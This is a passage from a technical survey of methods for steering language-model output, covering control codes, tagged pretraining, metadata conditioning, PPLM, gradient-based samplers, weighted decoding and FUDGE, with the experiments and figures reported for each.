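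Source attribution therefore measures resemblance, and it cannot show which document a sentence came from. It has to choose among CTRL's own sources, even for a text that came from none of them. A small change in the text can also change the result. The method ranked a subreddit for unpopular opinions first for "Global warming is a lie." but ranked one for simple explanations first when the full stop was removed. It also doesn't measure truth. The science subreddit was among the top three sources both for that claim and for the statement that global warming is real, since people who argue about a claim repeat it in the same places.

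### What comes along with a code

Some codes have misleading names. "Diet" stands for a subreddit about ketogenic diets, and "Alone" stands for one about choosing not to have children. A code's meaning depends only on the texts that followed it in training, including their format, their usual length and their writers' opinions. Yang and Klein's objection to fine-tuning therefore applies here too, because someone who chooses five-star reviews to get cheerful prose will also get text about shopping.

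CTRL is also limited by its fixed list of codes, but users can partly get around this by inventing URLs, because a URL consists of words that the model can combine in new ways.

### Adding codes afterwards

Adding codes takes much less computation than training CTRL did. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, fine-tuned CTRL to write one-sentence arguments from codes that combine a topic, a stance and an aspect. For example, "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" is the code for an argument against nuclear energy that concerns cancer.

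No existing collection had labels like these, so Schiller and colleagues made them. They collected up to 1.5 million documents for each of eight topics, from web pages and from Reddit comments, and split them into sentences. One classifier removed sentences that were not arguments, a second labeled the rest as for or against, and a third, trained on 5,032 arguments marked by paid annotators, picked out the aspects. Arguments with the same three labels then went into one training document, with the code in front of each sequence. The 1.6 million sentences took about five days on a single graphics processor. They trained one model on the web pages and another on the Reddit comments.

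Initially, the new models usually generated a very short phrase as the first argument after a control code, because they treated the code as the start of a sentence and completed it. Adding a full stop or colon after the code fixed this.

When classifiers supply the labels, the model learns their mistakes as part of what each code means. The stance classifier scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, so a noticeable share of the sentences labelled "CON" probably argued in favour. But any property a classifier can recognize can become a code, including properties that no website records.

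### Tagging text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used only two codes, a "good" tag and a "bad" tag. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. In the main experiment, a classifier scored every sentence of the training text for offensive language. Sentences that scored below a threshold for offensiveness got the good tag in front of them, and the others got the bad tag. They found that tagging single sentences worked much better than putting one tag on a whole sequence, as CTRL does with its source codes.

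The researchers started each sample with the good tag and blocked the model from producing more tags. They then scored 4,096 samples with a classifier. The average probability of offensiveness was 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training and 0.0011 for the model trained with tags, about thirteen times lower. Because the same classifier had also chosen the tags, some of the improvement may reflect its quirks.

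Tagging bad sentences instead of deleting them lets the model learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from them, while the good tag steers it away from writing in the same way. Korbak and colleagues ran two further experiments, on avoiding personal information and on writing tidy Python code. Deleting low-scoring documents moved the model's output noticeably further from that of a stronger model, GPT-3 or its code-writing relative Codex, which they took as a rough sign of lost ability. Tagging mostly preserved ability, although the tagged models did worse than ordinary ones at solving programming problems. Tagged models also remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. Over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that provoke offensive replies, the tagged model's offensiveness scores kept rising, though they stayed well below those of the ordinary model.

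Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the tags later, after a model had trained without them on the first half or nine-tenths of the data. This required extending the vocabulary during training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that each new tag's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, started near the average of the existing tokens' embeddings. On personal information, where lower scores are better, tagging throughout gave 0.0013, tagging the second half gave 0.0018, and tagging only the last tenth gave 0.0023. Models that started later also saw far fewer tags in total, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from starting early and how much from having more tagged text.

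### Predicting the tag

A tag can also go inside a text, so that the model learns to predict it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content into harmful training passages, with a 5% chance at each position. During generation, an algorithm called SafeBeam keeps several drafts at once and drops those where the model gives the tag a high probability of coming next.

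This restores the continuation probability. Markers can appear near the start of a harmful passage, so the probability of a marker after an innocent-looking opening partly reflects the probability that the passage will turn out to be harmful. The model produces this estimate along with its other next-token probabilities, without a separate classifier. In principle, the signal should weaken as a text grows without markers. A harmful passage of 100 tokens would contain no markers only about 0.6% of the time, so a perfect predictor would treat their absence as strong evidence that the passage is harmless.

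Maini and colleagues report that their full recipe cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. The recipe also included filtering, rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals, so the marker accounts for only part of the drop. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety measures began, using models with 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. With SafeBeam, the safest models were those trained with the marker and the other measures from the beginning. With ordinary sampling, the safest untuned models were those that first trained on safe text alone for 20% or 60% of the tokens. Steering by the marker seems to need long exposure to it. However, here too an earlier start meant more tagged text, and the main runs combined the marker with rewritten passages and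 refusals.

### Web addresses as training labels

Researchers have since revived CTRL's use of URLs for a different purpose, getting more out of the same training data. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to match the first model.

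The final stretch of training without addresses matters a great deal, because the model's average without an address fell to 50.3% when every training document had one. CTRL is always given a code, so it did not need to be trained for use without one.

The web addresses also steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 54.7% without an address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting from Wikipedia's address made random samples less toxic for both the ordinary model and the one trained with addresses, but the effect was larger for the latter.

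In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. Labels therefore seem to speed up learning as long as they show which documents belong together. But an invented address for a quiz site can steer the model only if the model connects the words in the address with quizzes. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

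The labels that speed up training may not be the best ones for steering. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared several kinds of label in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With full URLs or finely graded quality scores, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Three broad quality grades did not help, and neither did labels for 24 topics and 24 formats. But Fan and colleagues cite earlier findings that topic and format labels give stronger control over the output than website names do. A person can choose more easily from broad labels, although these give the network less information about each document.

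### When labels do harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, looked for the drawbacks of labels using artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each label meant. Each text came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. In training, half of the texts had labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and the other half had blanks. The table shows how often the models' continuations of unlabelled texts were grammatical.

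| Choices revealed in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

After a five-token prompt, the models that had seen detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts they recovered, and those with one or three labels usually did slightly better than the model with none. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction in two:

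P(rest | prompt) = sum over labels of P(rest | prompt, label) × P(label | prompt)

Labels in training make the first factor easier to learn, but they give the model less practice at the second, working out the label from the text. This stops mattering when a long prompt makes the label obvious. The average error in predicting the next token was nearly the same for all four models, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the failure.

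This is a problem mainly for models that must also work without labels. When the user supplies the code, the model does not have to guess it, and prediction errors fell substantially when Higuchi and colleagues supplied the labels at test time. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to natural language, since a few ordinary words often reveal more about a text's source than five symbols of an artificial grammar do.

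Labels in training may also add little when a plain prompt can carry the same information. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained some models on news articles with the URL, country and continent in front, and others on the same articles without these labels. They then asked both kinds of model questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and put the country in the prompt. A pair of questions counted as a success if the model's preference switched to the locally correct answer when the country changed. Training with labels raised the success rate from 6.04% to 7.78% at one billion parameters, and from 21.36% to 24.13% at three billion. The larger model trained without labels still did far better than the smaller model trained with them, even though it was given the country only in the prompt.

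## Pushing the model's internal state with gradients

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) can steer a model trained without control codes. It adjusts numbers that the network computes from the text so far. Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, released the method in December 2019.

### How PPLM produces one token

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network made of many layers. In each layer, every token has a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens to give each one a weight, then adds up their values using those weights. Software normally stores the keys and values so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. Earlier tokens affect later predictions only through these stored numbers, so changing the numbers changes how the text continues.

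PPLM repeats the following steps for each token:

1. A forward pass runs the text through the network and gives the next-token probabilities.
2. The attribute model computes a score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the attribute.
3. A backward pass calculates how fast the score would rise if each stored number increased slightly. Together, these rates form the gradient.
4. PPLM moves the stored numbers a short distance along the gradient. It goes through steps 1 to 4 between 3 and 10 times.
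5. Another forward pass, using the changed keys and values, gives new next-token probabilities.
6. PPLM combines the new probabilities with the original ones and draws one token.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g ÷ ‖g‖^γ

H stands for the stored keys and values, and ΔH for the total change to them, which starts at zero. The gradient of log P(a | H + ΔH) is g, and PPLM calculates its length, ‖g‖, separately for each layer. The step size α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 leaves GPT-2 unchanged.

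The exponent γ controls how the length of the gradient affects the step. Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1 for classifiers, which divides the gradient by its own length, so every step has length α. For word lists, they set γ to 1.5 and used the largest gradient length so far in the text instead of the current one. A gradient a quarter as long as the largest so far then moves the stored numbers only a quarter as far. They did this because a listed word should appear somewhere in the passage but not at every position, so PPLM should push less where such words fit badly.

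PPLM can also restrict the changes to a window of recent tokens. For word lists, a window of five gave more fluent text than changing the whole history, and it needs less computation. These are the settings from the main experiments:

| Setting | Word lists | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exponent γ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
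| Tokens whose keys and values change | Last 5 | All | All |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion weight | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) | 0.95 | 0.9 |

### Staying close to GPT-2

The last two settings keep the text fluent. Moving along the gradient raises the attribute score whether or not the result is good English, so PPLM must keep the model close to its ordinary behaviour. It first does this within the updates. Before computing each gradient, it subtracts from the score 0.01 times the KL divergence between the changed and original next-token probabilities. This discourages updates that raise the score a little but distort the probabilities a lot.

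The fusion weight, w, applies afterwards, when PPLM combines the two sets of probabilities:

final probability ∝ (probability after the updates)ʷ × (probability before)¹⁻ʷ

Suppose the updates raise a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.05. With w = 0.9, the formula gives 0.05^0.9 × 0.01^0.1, or about 0.043. The results for all words add up to less than one, so rescaling then raises each of them slightly.

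Fusion has a larger effect on words to which GPT-2 originally gave a very low probability. If the original probability was one in a million and the updates raised it to 0.05, the formula gives about 0.017. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.046 for the first word and 0.045 for this one, so a plausible word and an absurd one would end up with almost the same probability. PPLM then samples from the ten most likely tokens.

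### Scoring with a word list

For a bag of words, the attribute score is the logarithm of the total probability that the listed words have of coming next:

log P(a | x) = log (P(w₁) + P(w₂) + … + P(wₖ))

If "planet" has a probability of 0.002 and "orbit" and "telescope" have 0.001 each, the sum is 0.004. Doubling the sum raises the score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Each word affects the gradient in proportion to its share of the sum, so "planet" counts for half, and PPLM pushes hardest toward whichever listed word is already most likely.

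The score counts only the listed words, but related words also become more likely because the changes affect the network's representation of the whole passage. In one science sample, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first word from the list. Multiplying the probabilities of the listed words directly could not have this effect.

The lists came from an educational website, and some of their words are ambiguous, such as "will", "case" and "family" in the legal list. The space list has only 18 words, and one of them is "space" itself. When Dathathri and colleagues combined this list with the opening "The pizza", they got a paragraph about restaurant seating that included the phrase "space for an outdoor space space". The paragraph scores well on the list but has nothing to do with astronomy.

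### Scoring with a classifier

For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on sentences from film reviews. Its input is the average of GPT-2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model produces for each token before turning them into next-token scores. Because GPT-2 has already encoded the text in these states, about a thousand parameters per attribute are enough.

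To judge the next token, the classifier needs that token's hidden state, which exists only after the token has gone through the network. Drawing the token at random would break the gradient, because a tiny change to the stored numbers would nearly always leave the same token drawn and the score unchanged, and would occasionally switch the token abruptly.

PPLM avoids this by feeding in a blend of the embeddings of every possible next token, weighted by probability. If "delicious" has a probability of 0.6 and "dreadful" has 0.4, the blend is 0.6 times the embedding of "delicious" plus 0.4 times that of "dreadful". When an update raises the probability of "delicious" to 0.61, the blend changes slightly, and the classifier's score changes with it. The backward pass can therefore compute the gradient of the score with respect to the keys and values.

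The blend biases the estimate, because the score of an average embedding generally differs from the average of the words' separate scores. The blend also doesn't correspond to any real word. Dathathri and colleagues considered two established alternatives, one of which works with sampled words, but expected both to need more updates.

### Topic and sentiment tests

The topic test covered science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. Dathathri and colleagues used 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and collected three texts for each combination of topic and opening, or 420 texts for each version of the method. Nine professional annotators compared texts in pairs without knowing which version had produced them. They marked which text fitted the topic better, or chose "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority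 decided. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

The sentiment test worked the same way, with 15 openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake", and 45 texts for each of the two sentiments. In both tests, reranking meant generating ten texts, discarding repetitive ones and keeping those with the highest attribute scores: three for topics and one for sentiment.

| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
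|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Steering accounts for almost all of the improvement on topics. Reranking did less than it could have. At a rate of 11.1%, ten drafts contain about one text on the topic, so a perfect judge choosing three of them would have made about a third of its selections on topic. With the word list as judge, only 15.8% were. The list seems much better at pushing GPT-2 toward a topic than at recognizing the topic in a finished text. Results also varied widely between topics. With steering and reranking together, 69.4% of the politics texts were on topic, but only 27.2% of the military texts were.

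For sentiment, the classifier contributed as much by selecting texts as by steering them, and steering worked mainly in the positive direction, a difference that is lost in the average. Steering alone raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%, a change well within chance for a sample of this size. In a smaller test on clickbait, steering alone lowered the share of suitable texts from 36.3% to 33.3%, while steering and reranking together raised it to 60.7%. The 73.7% figure is for the best of ten steered drafts, and a user who generates only one should expect a considerably lower rate.

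Steering with the sentiment classifier also lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Reranking recovered part of this loss, perhaps because it removed the repetitive texts. A separate classifier, trained on another set of film reviews, ranked the four versions in nearly the same order as the annotators did, but with smaller differences between them. It classified 52.2% of plain GPT-2's texts and 78.8% of the steered and reranked ones as showing the intended sentiment.

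### Comparisons with other methods

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM's steered and reranked texts with those of three other systems. The first was CTRL, using its closest codes. The second was weighted decoding, which here either made each listed word eleven times as likely before rescaling or multiplied each token's probability by the sentiment classifier's score. The third was a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for positive text with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs people prefer. Annotators judged PPLM separately against each system, so its score changes from row to row.

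| Other system | Topic: other system | Topic: PPLM | Sentiment: other system | Sentiment: PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 with reinforcement learning | – | – | 13.3% | 84.4% |

Fluency was close in most of these comparisons. On topics, PPLM scored 3.61 to CTRL's 3.63 and 3.87 to weighted decoding's 3.48. On sentiment, PPLM scored 3.36 to CTRL's 3.54, 3.75 to weighted decoding's 3.67, and 3.68 to the fine-tuned GPT-2's 3.31.

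PPLM thus roughly matched CTRL, although CTRL is a much larger model. But PPLM had an advantage, because each of its texts was the best of ten drafts, while CTRL produced only one per opening. The topic comparison covered five topics, because CTRL had no codes for space or the military. CTRL's results depended heavily on the code. All of its texts with the "Christianity" code fitted the topic of religion, but only a quarter of those with the "Legal" code fitted law.

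On law, weighted decoding reached 63.3%, higher than the 40.6% that PPLM with reranking reached in the main test. The fine-tuned GPT-2's low score of 13.3% is harder to interpret, because a more detailed table in the paper gives 26.7% and the separate sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of the same model's texts as positive. By either figure, annotators clearly preferred PPLM's texts. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) has since re-tested PPLM alongside other systems under the same conditions.

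### Toxicity tests

To reduce toxic language, PPLM uses a classifier trained on toxic internet comments and moves the keys and values in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues tried this on two kinds of prompt, generating 50 texts for each prompt before steering and 50 after. Four volunteers labelled each text as toxic or not. The team did not rerank the texts, so the results show the effect of steering alone.

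The ordinary prompts were single words naming a group of people:

| Prompt | Toxic texts, plain GPT-2 | Toxic texts, PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and for one group the count rose. Across all three prompts, the number of toxic texts fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which could easily be due to chance.

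The other prompts were ten adversarial triggers, strings of mostly unconnected words that a search program had found to make GPT-2 produce racist text. PPLM reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). The rate fell for every trigger, to between 2% and 12%. This may be because such triggers depend on the exact numbers inside the network. PPLM changes the keys and values of the trigger itself, which may be enough to stop it from working, while the effect of an ordinary word is possibly harder to disrupt.

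A later test on ordinary web text also found little benefit. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) applied PPLM to GPT-2 Large with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. PPLM lowered the toxicity score by only 3.15 and made the text more repetitive. The paper's own method, which steers with a smaller model trained to be toxic, lowered the score by 23.08.

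### What goes wrong

The gradient shows how to raise a score, but some changes that raise it have nothing to do with the attribute. Image-recognition researchers had already found that following gradients can produce meaningless pictures that a classifier labels with great confidence. The same happens with text when the steering is too strong. Dathathri and colleagues started from "The potato" and steered toward science with increasing step sizes. At 0.001, GPT-2 still described a vegetable. At 0.01, it wrote about researchers at Johns Hopkins University and genetically modified crops. At 0.05, it soon began to repeat "experiment", a word on the science list, and at 0.1 it produced almost nothing else. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens prevented the repetition in the printed examples.

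The KL term and the fusion step make such failures rarer, but they only compare next-token probabilities. Once the text contains a few odd words, plain GPT-2 also assigns a higher probability to further odd words, so staying close to GPT-2 no longer helps much.

PPLM's score also covers only the next token, whereas the exact rule needs the continuation probability. The word list measures how likely a listed word is to come next, and the classifier scores the text so far plus one blended token. A list containing "library" therefore favours using that word early, whether or not it fits the story yet.

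The problem is clear when several attributes are combined. One sample, which had to be positive and suit winter, politics and the kitchen, opened with Vladimir Putin signing a law about oil companies and then abruptly turned to praise for frozen food. Each part satisfies some of the conditions, but the score doesn't reward connecting the parts. Rhyming couplets show the same weakness, since the last word of a line has to fit a plan that began several words earlier.

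The remaining drawback is slow generation. With ten updates per token, a text of 100 tokens takes a thousand backward passes, and generating ten drafts for reranking multiplies the work by ten. Even without reranking, PPLM ran 7.7 times slower than plain GPT-2 in tests reported in *Leashing the Inner Demons*.

### Revising a whole draft

A program that could revise earlier words in the light of later ones would not have to look ahead. *Back to the Future* (2020) took a step in this direction with DeLorean, a method that alternates forward and backward passes over a draft so that it fits both the text before it and the text that should follow. Later methods describe the task with an energy function, a single number that is low when a draft is fluent and meets the conditions. They start with a draft of fixed length and change all of its positions together:

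draft ← draft − η × gradient of the energy + random noise

The step size is η. The noise leads the program to different drafts instead of always reaching the same one. This procedure is Langevin dynamics, which physicists devised to describe particles that drift downhill while other particles jostle them.

The formula requires a draft that can change by small amounts, which words can't do. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) solves this by storing a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position. It typically adjusts these scores over 2,000 steps, adding less noise as it goes. It then produces text from left to right, choosing from GPT-2's most likely next tokens the one with the highest stored score.

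COLD can directly use the kind of score that a summary requires, because one of its energy terms measures how probable a fixed later text is, given the draft. In principle that text could be "TL;DR:" and a summary, and the gradient would then carry information from the summary back to the first word of the article. Qin and colleagues tested a much shorter task, writing a single sentence to link a given beginning and end. Annotators rated the coherence of the whole story on a five-point scale, and the averages were 2.96 for COLD, 2.87 for DeLorean and 2.70 for GPT-2 without access to the ending. COLD's advantage is small, and in a separate test on rewriting story endings it took 33.6 seconds per text with the largest GPT-2.

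Memory also limits the length of the text, because this approach stores a score for every possible token at every position. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, found that a version of it ran out of memory beyond about 20 tokens, even on their largest graphics processor. Their own method, MuCoLa, can handle up to 500 tokens because it stores only one embedding per position, which takes far less memory. After each step, it replaces every embedding with the nearest one that belongs to a real word. Without this replacement, most low-energy drafts were garbled, as PPLM's output is when it pushes too hard.

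MuCoLa also treats conditions as thresholds. A user might require the probability of toxicity to stay below 0.01. The penalty grows while a draft breaks the limit and shrinks toward zero once the draft meets it, leaving only GPT-2's own probability in the energy. For each of 10,000 prompts, Kumar and colleagues generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52.0% for plain GPT-2 Large to 8.8%, with little change in fluency. But generation took 15 to 20 times as long as usual, and outputs of 50 tokens often ended in repetition.

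### Do these methods sample correctly?

In theory, Langevin dynamics with suitable steps and noise produces drafts in the proportions that the energy function specifies, rather than just finding one good draft. This would be exact conditioning if the energy function were set up for it. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that neither COLD nor MuCoLa produces drafts in those proportions, however long it runs.

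COLD's drafts move through a continuous space where most points correspond to no text, and the relative probabilities there can be quite different from those among real sentences. MuCoLa returns to real words after each step, but it uses only the gradient of the energy at those words. These gradients cannot determine the right probabilities, because two energy functions can have the same gradients at every real text and still give the texts different probabilities.

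Du and colleagues measured the error on a toy language model with only two tokens, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one, while MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. The standard remedy is to compare each proposed change with the current draft and sometimes reject it, using a formula that restores the right proportions. Adding this test to MuCoLa would require integrals that are too hard to compute, so Du and colleagues designed new samplers that choose directly among real words. These generally produced more fluent text and followed the conditions better. However, they are guaranteed to sample from the correct distribution only in the limit of many steps, and there is no guarantee that they will produce a correct sample quickly.

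### Returning to left-to-right drafts

Changing all positions at once loses one of GPT-2's strengths, which is that it chooses each word based on the words before it. *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) keeps this left-to-right order. It writes a complete draft, scores it, and uses the gradient to adjust biases, which are numbers added to the logits at each position. It then writes the draft again with the new biases, and repeats this until the draft meets the condition or it reaches a limit. The biases are weighted less toward the end of the draft, because early changes already affect everything after them.

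BOLT feeds real words into the network, whereas PPLM uses a blend. To get a gradient anyway, the backward pass treats the choice of each word as if it were a smooth calculation. When steering sentiment, BOLT produced 13.8 tokens per second, compared with 2.0 for COLD and 0.8 for MuCoLa. Annotators who compared its texts with those of MuCoLa and one other method chose BOLT's as the most fluent 74.4% of the time. However, they found the intended sentiment in 56.7% of BOLT's texts, compared with 65.0% of MuCoLa's. BOLT also had trouble when a sentence had to include more than three given keywords, because the extra updates this required made the text less fluent.

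Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, replaced BOLT's numerical biases with words. Their method, DAB, uses the gradient to pick a guide word for each position, then rewrites the draft from left to right, favouring words whose embeddings are close to the guide word's. The guide words need not form a sentence, because GPT-2 still writes the text. DAB ran more than twice as fast as BOLT because it does not send gradients back through the writing of the draft. The results below are for positive sentiment, measured by a classifier that none of the methods used for steering.

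| Method | What the gradient changes | Average probability of positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Word scores at every position | 0.515 | 15.9 |
| MuCoLa | Embeddings at every position | 0.843 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | Biases on a left-to-right draft | 0.747 | 9.9 |
| DAB | Guide words for a left-to-right draft | 0.894 | 11.8 |

These texts were at most 50 tokens long, and Pynadath and Zhang did not test several conditions at once, so the results provide little evidence about writing a whole article that follows a detailed summary.

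In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) also tested gradients on a much stronger model, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. They used a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. An earlier method that pushes the logits along the reward model's gradient lowered the average helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34, and its answers were often incoherent. Choosing the best of 64 ordinary answers raised the score to 8.67 without any gradients.

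Lin and Zhang therefore intervene only where Llama's next-token probabilities are widely spread, a sign that the text could continue in several ways. There, their program uses the gradient to choose one token, inserts it and lets Llama continue normally until the next uncertain point. It tries several tokens this way and keeps the continuation with the highest reward. They report the largest gains on prompts designed to make the model give harmful answers.

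## Reweighting the next token with a classifier

Weighted decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by an attribute score, then rescales the results to sum to one. It needs only the model's next-token probabilities, whereas PPLM needs access to the network's internals to compute gradients. Weighted decoding can therefore steer a model that runs on a company's servers, as long as the company returns those probabilities.

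### One step of weighted decoding

Suppose that the fixed model allows three next tokens, A, B and C, and that a classifier gives each of them an attribute score.

| Token | Model's probability | Attribute score | Product | New probability | New probability with scores to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |

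The products add up to 0.51, and dividing each by 0.51 gives the new probabilities. If the scores are the true continuation probabilities, this rule for the next token is exact, and 0.51 is the continuation probability before that token.

The last column shows a common way to steer harder: raising the scores to a power before multiplying. Any power other than one departs from Bayes' rule. A finished text either has a yes-or-no attribute or lacks it, so its score is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power doesn't change it. The correct distribution over finished texts is therefore the same for every power, and the correct next-token probabilities remain 0.35, 0.59 and 0.06. With the fifth power, three quarters of the texts open with A, and good texts that open with B or C become too rare.

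If the classifier gives finished texts graded scores, raising those scores to a power, such as the fifth, changes the target. The right score for an unfinished text is then the average of the fifth powers of its possible endings' scores, not the fifth power of their average. If half of the endings score 1 and half score 0, the average of the fifth powers is 0.5, while the fifth power of the average is about 0.03.

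A higher power can still be useful if the classifier is too cautious, or if the user cares more about getting the attribute than about keeping the model's proportions. The choice of what the classifier scores usually matters more than the power. Simple versions of weighted decoding score only the next token. Yang and Klein tested one that adds 4 to the logit of every word on a topic list, whatever the context. This makes each word about 55 times as likely before rescaling, and the output often just repeated the list.

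### Predicting how the text will turn out

FUDGE, which stands for Future Discriminators for Generation, replaces the score for the text so far with a prediction about the finished text. The training works as follows:

1. Take a finished text and label it according to whether it has the attribute.
2. Cut it into all its prefixes: the first token, the first two tokens, and so on.
3. Give every prefix the label of the whole text.
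4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the prefix.

Suppose that 1,000 of the training texts open with "The council met" and 120 of them turn out to be about a library. The classifier sees the same three words 1,000 times, with a positive label in 12% of cases, and the prediction that minimizes its error is 0.12. This is the continuation probability, provided that the training texts come from the fixed model. For two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein did draw them from it, sampling 10 million texts from GPT-2 medium. (The "twist functions" that some sequential Monte Carlo methods learn estimate the same quantity.)

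The classifiers are small recurrent networks that take the text itself as input, whereas PPLM's classifiers take GPT-2's hidden states. This difference mattered in the hardest test.

In that test, the program received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The line had to have ten syllables in iambic metre (alternating unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked these requirements.

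| Version | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE succeeded twice as often as fine-tuning, although its training texts contained practically no correct couplets. In one example, the line had to rhyme with "fear". FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer does not hold this information in an easily extracted form.

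The perplexity of FUDGE's lines was 60% higher than that of plain GPT-2's, and their grammaticality was lower. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since lines that rhyme and scan are rare in GPT-2's output and even exact conditioning would have to use less probable words. Shakespeare's score is low because the checker rejects loose rhymes, archaic pronunciations and words missing from its dictionary, so the score doesn't measure poetic skill. A program that blocked every word that broke the metre or rhyme could succeed every time, but Yang and Klein didn't do this because they wanted to keep the method general.

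### Combining predictors and limiting candidates

The couplet test used three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. FUDGE adds the logarithms of their outputs to GPT-2's logits, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Multiplying is correct if the attributes are independent given the text so far. If a prefix has a 0.5 chance of ending in the right metre and a 0.2 chance of ending in the right rhyme, multiplying gives a 0.1 chance of both. But if every ending that rhymed also had the right metre, the true chance would be 0.2.

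For topics, the classifier estimates the probability that a word from the topic list will appear in the rest of the text. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities for the whole list would require every word to appear. Yang and Klein wanted about four words, so they multiplied the sum by 4 and divided it by the length of the list. This raises each word's probability to a power below one, so the topic version of FUDGE also departs from Bayes' rule.

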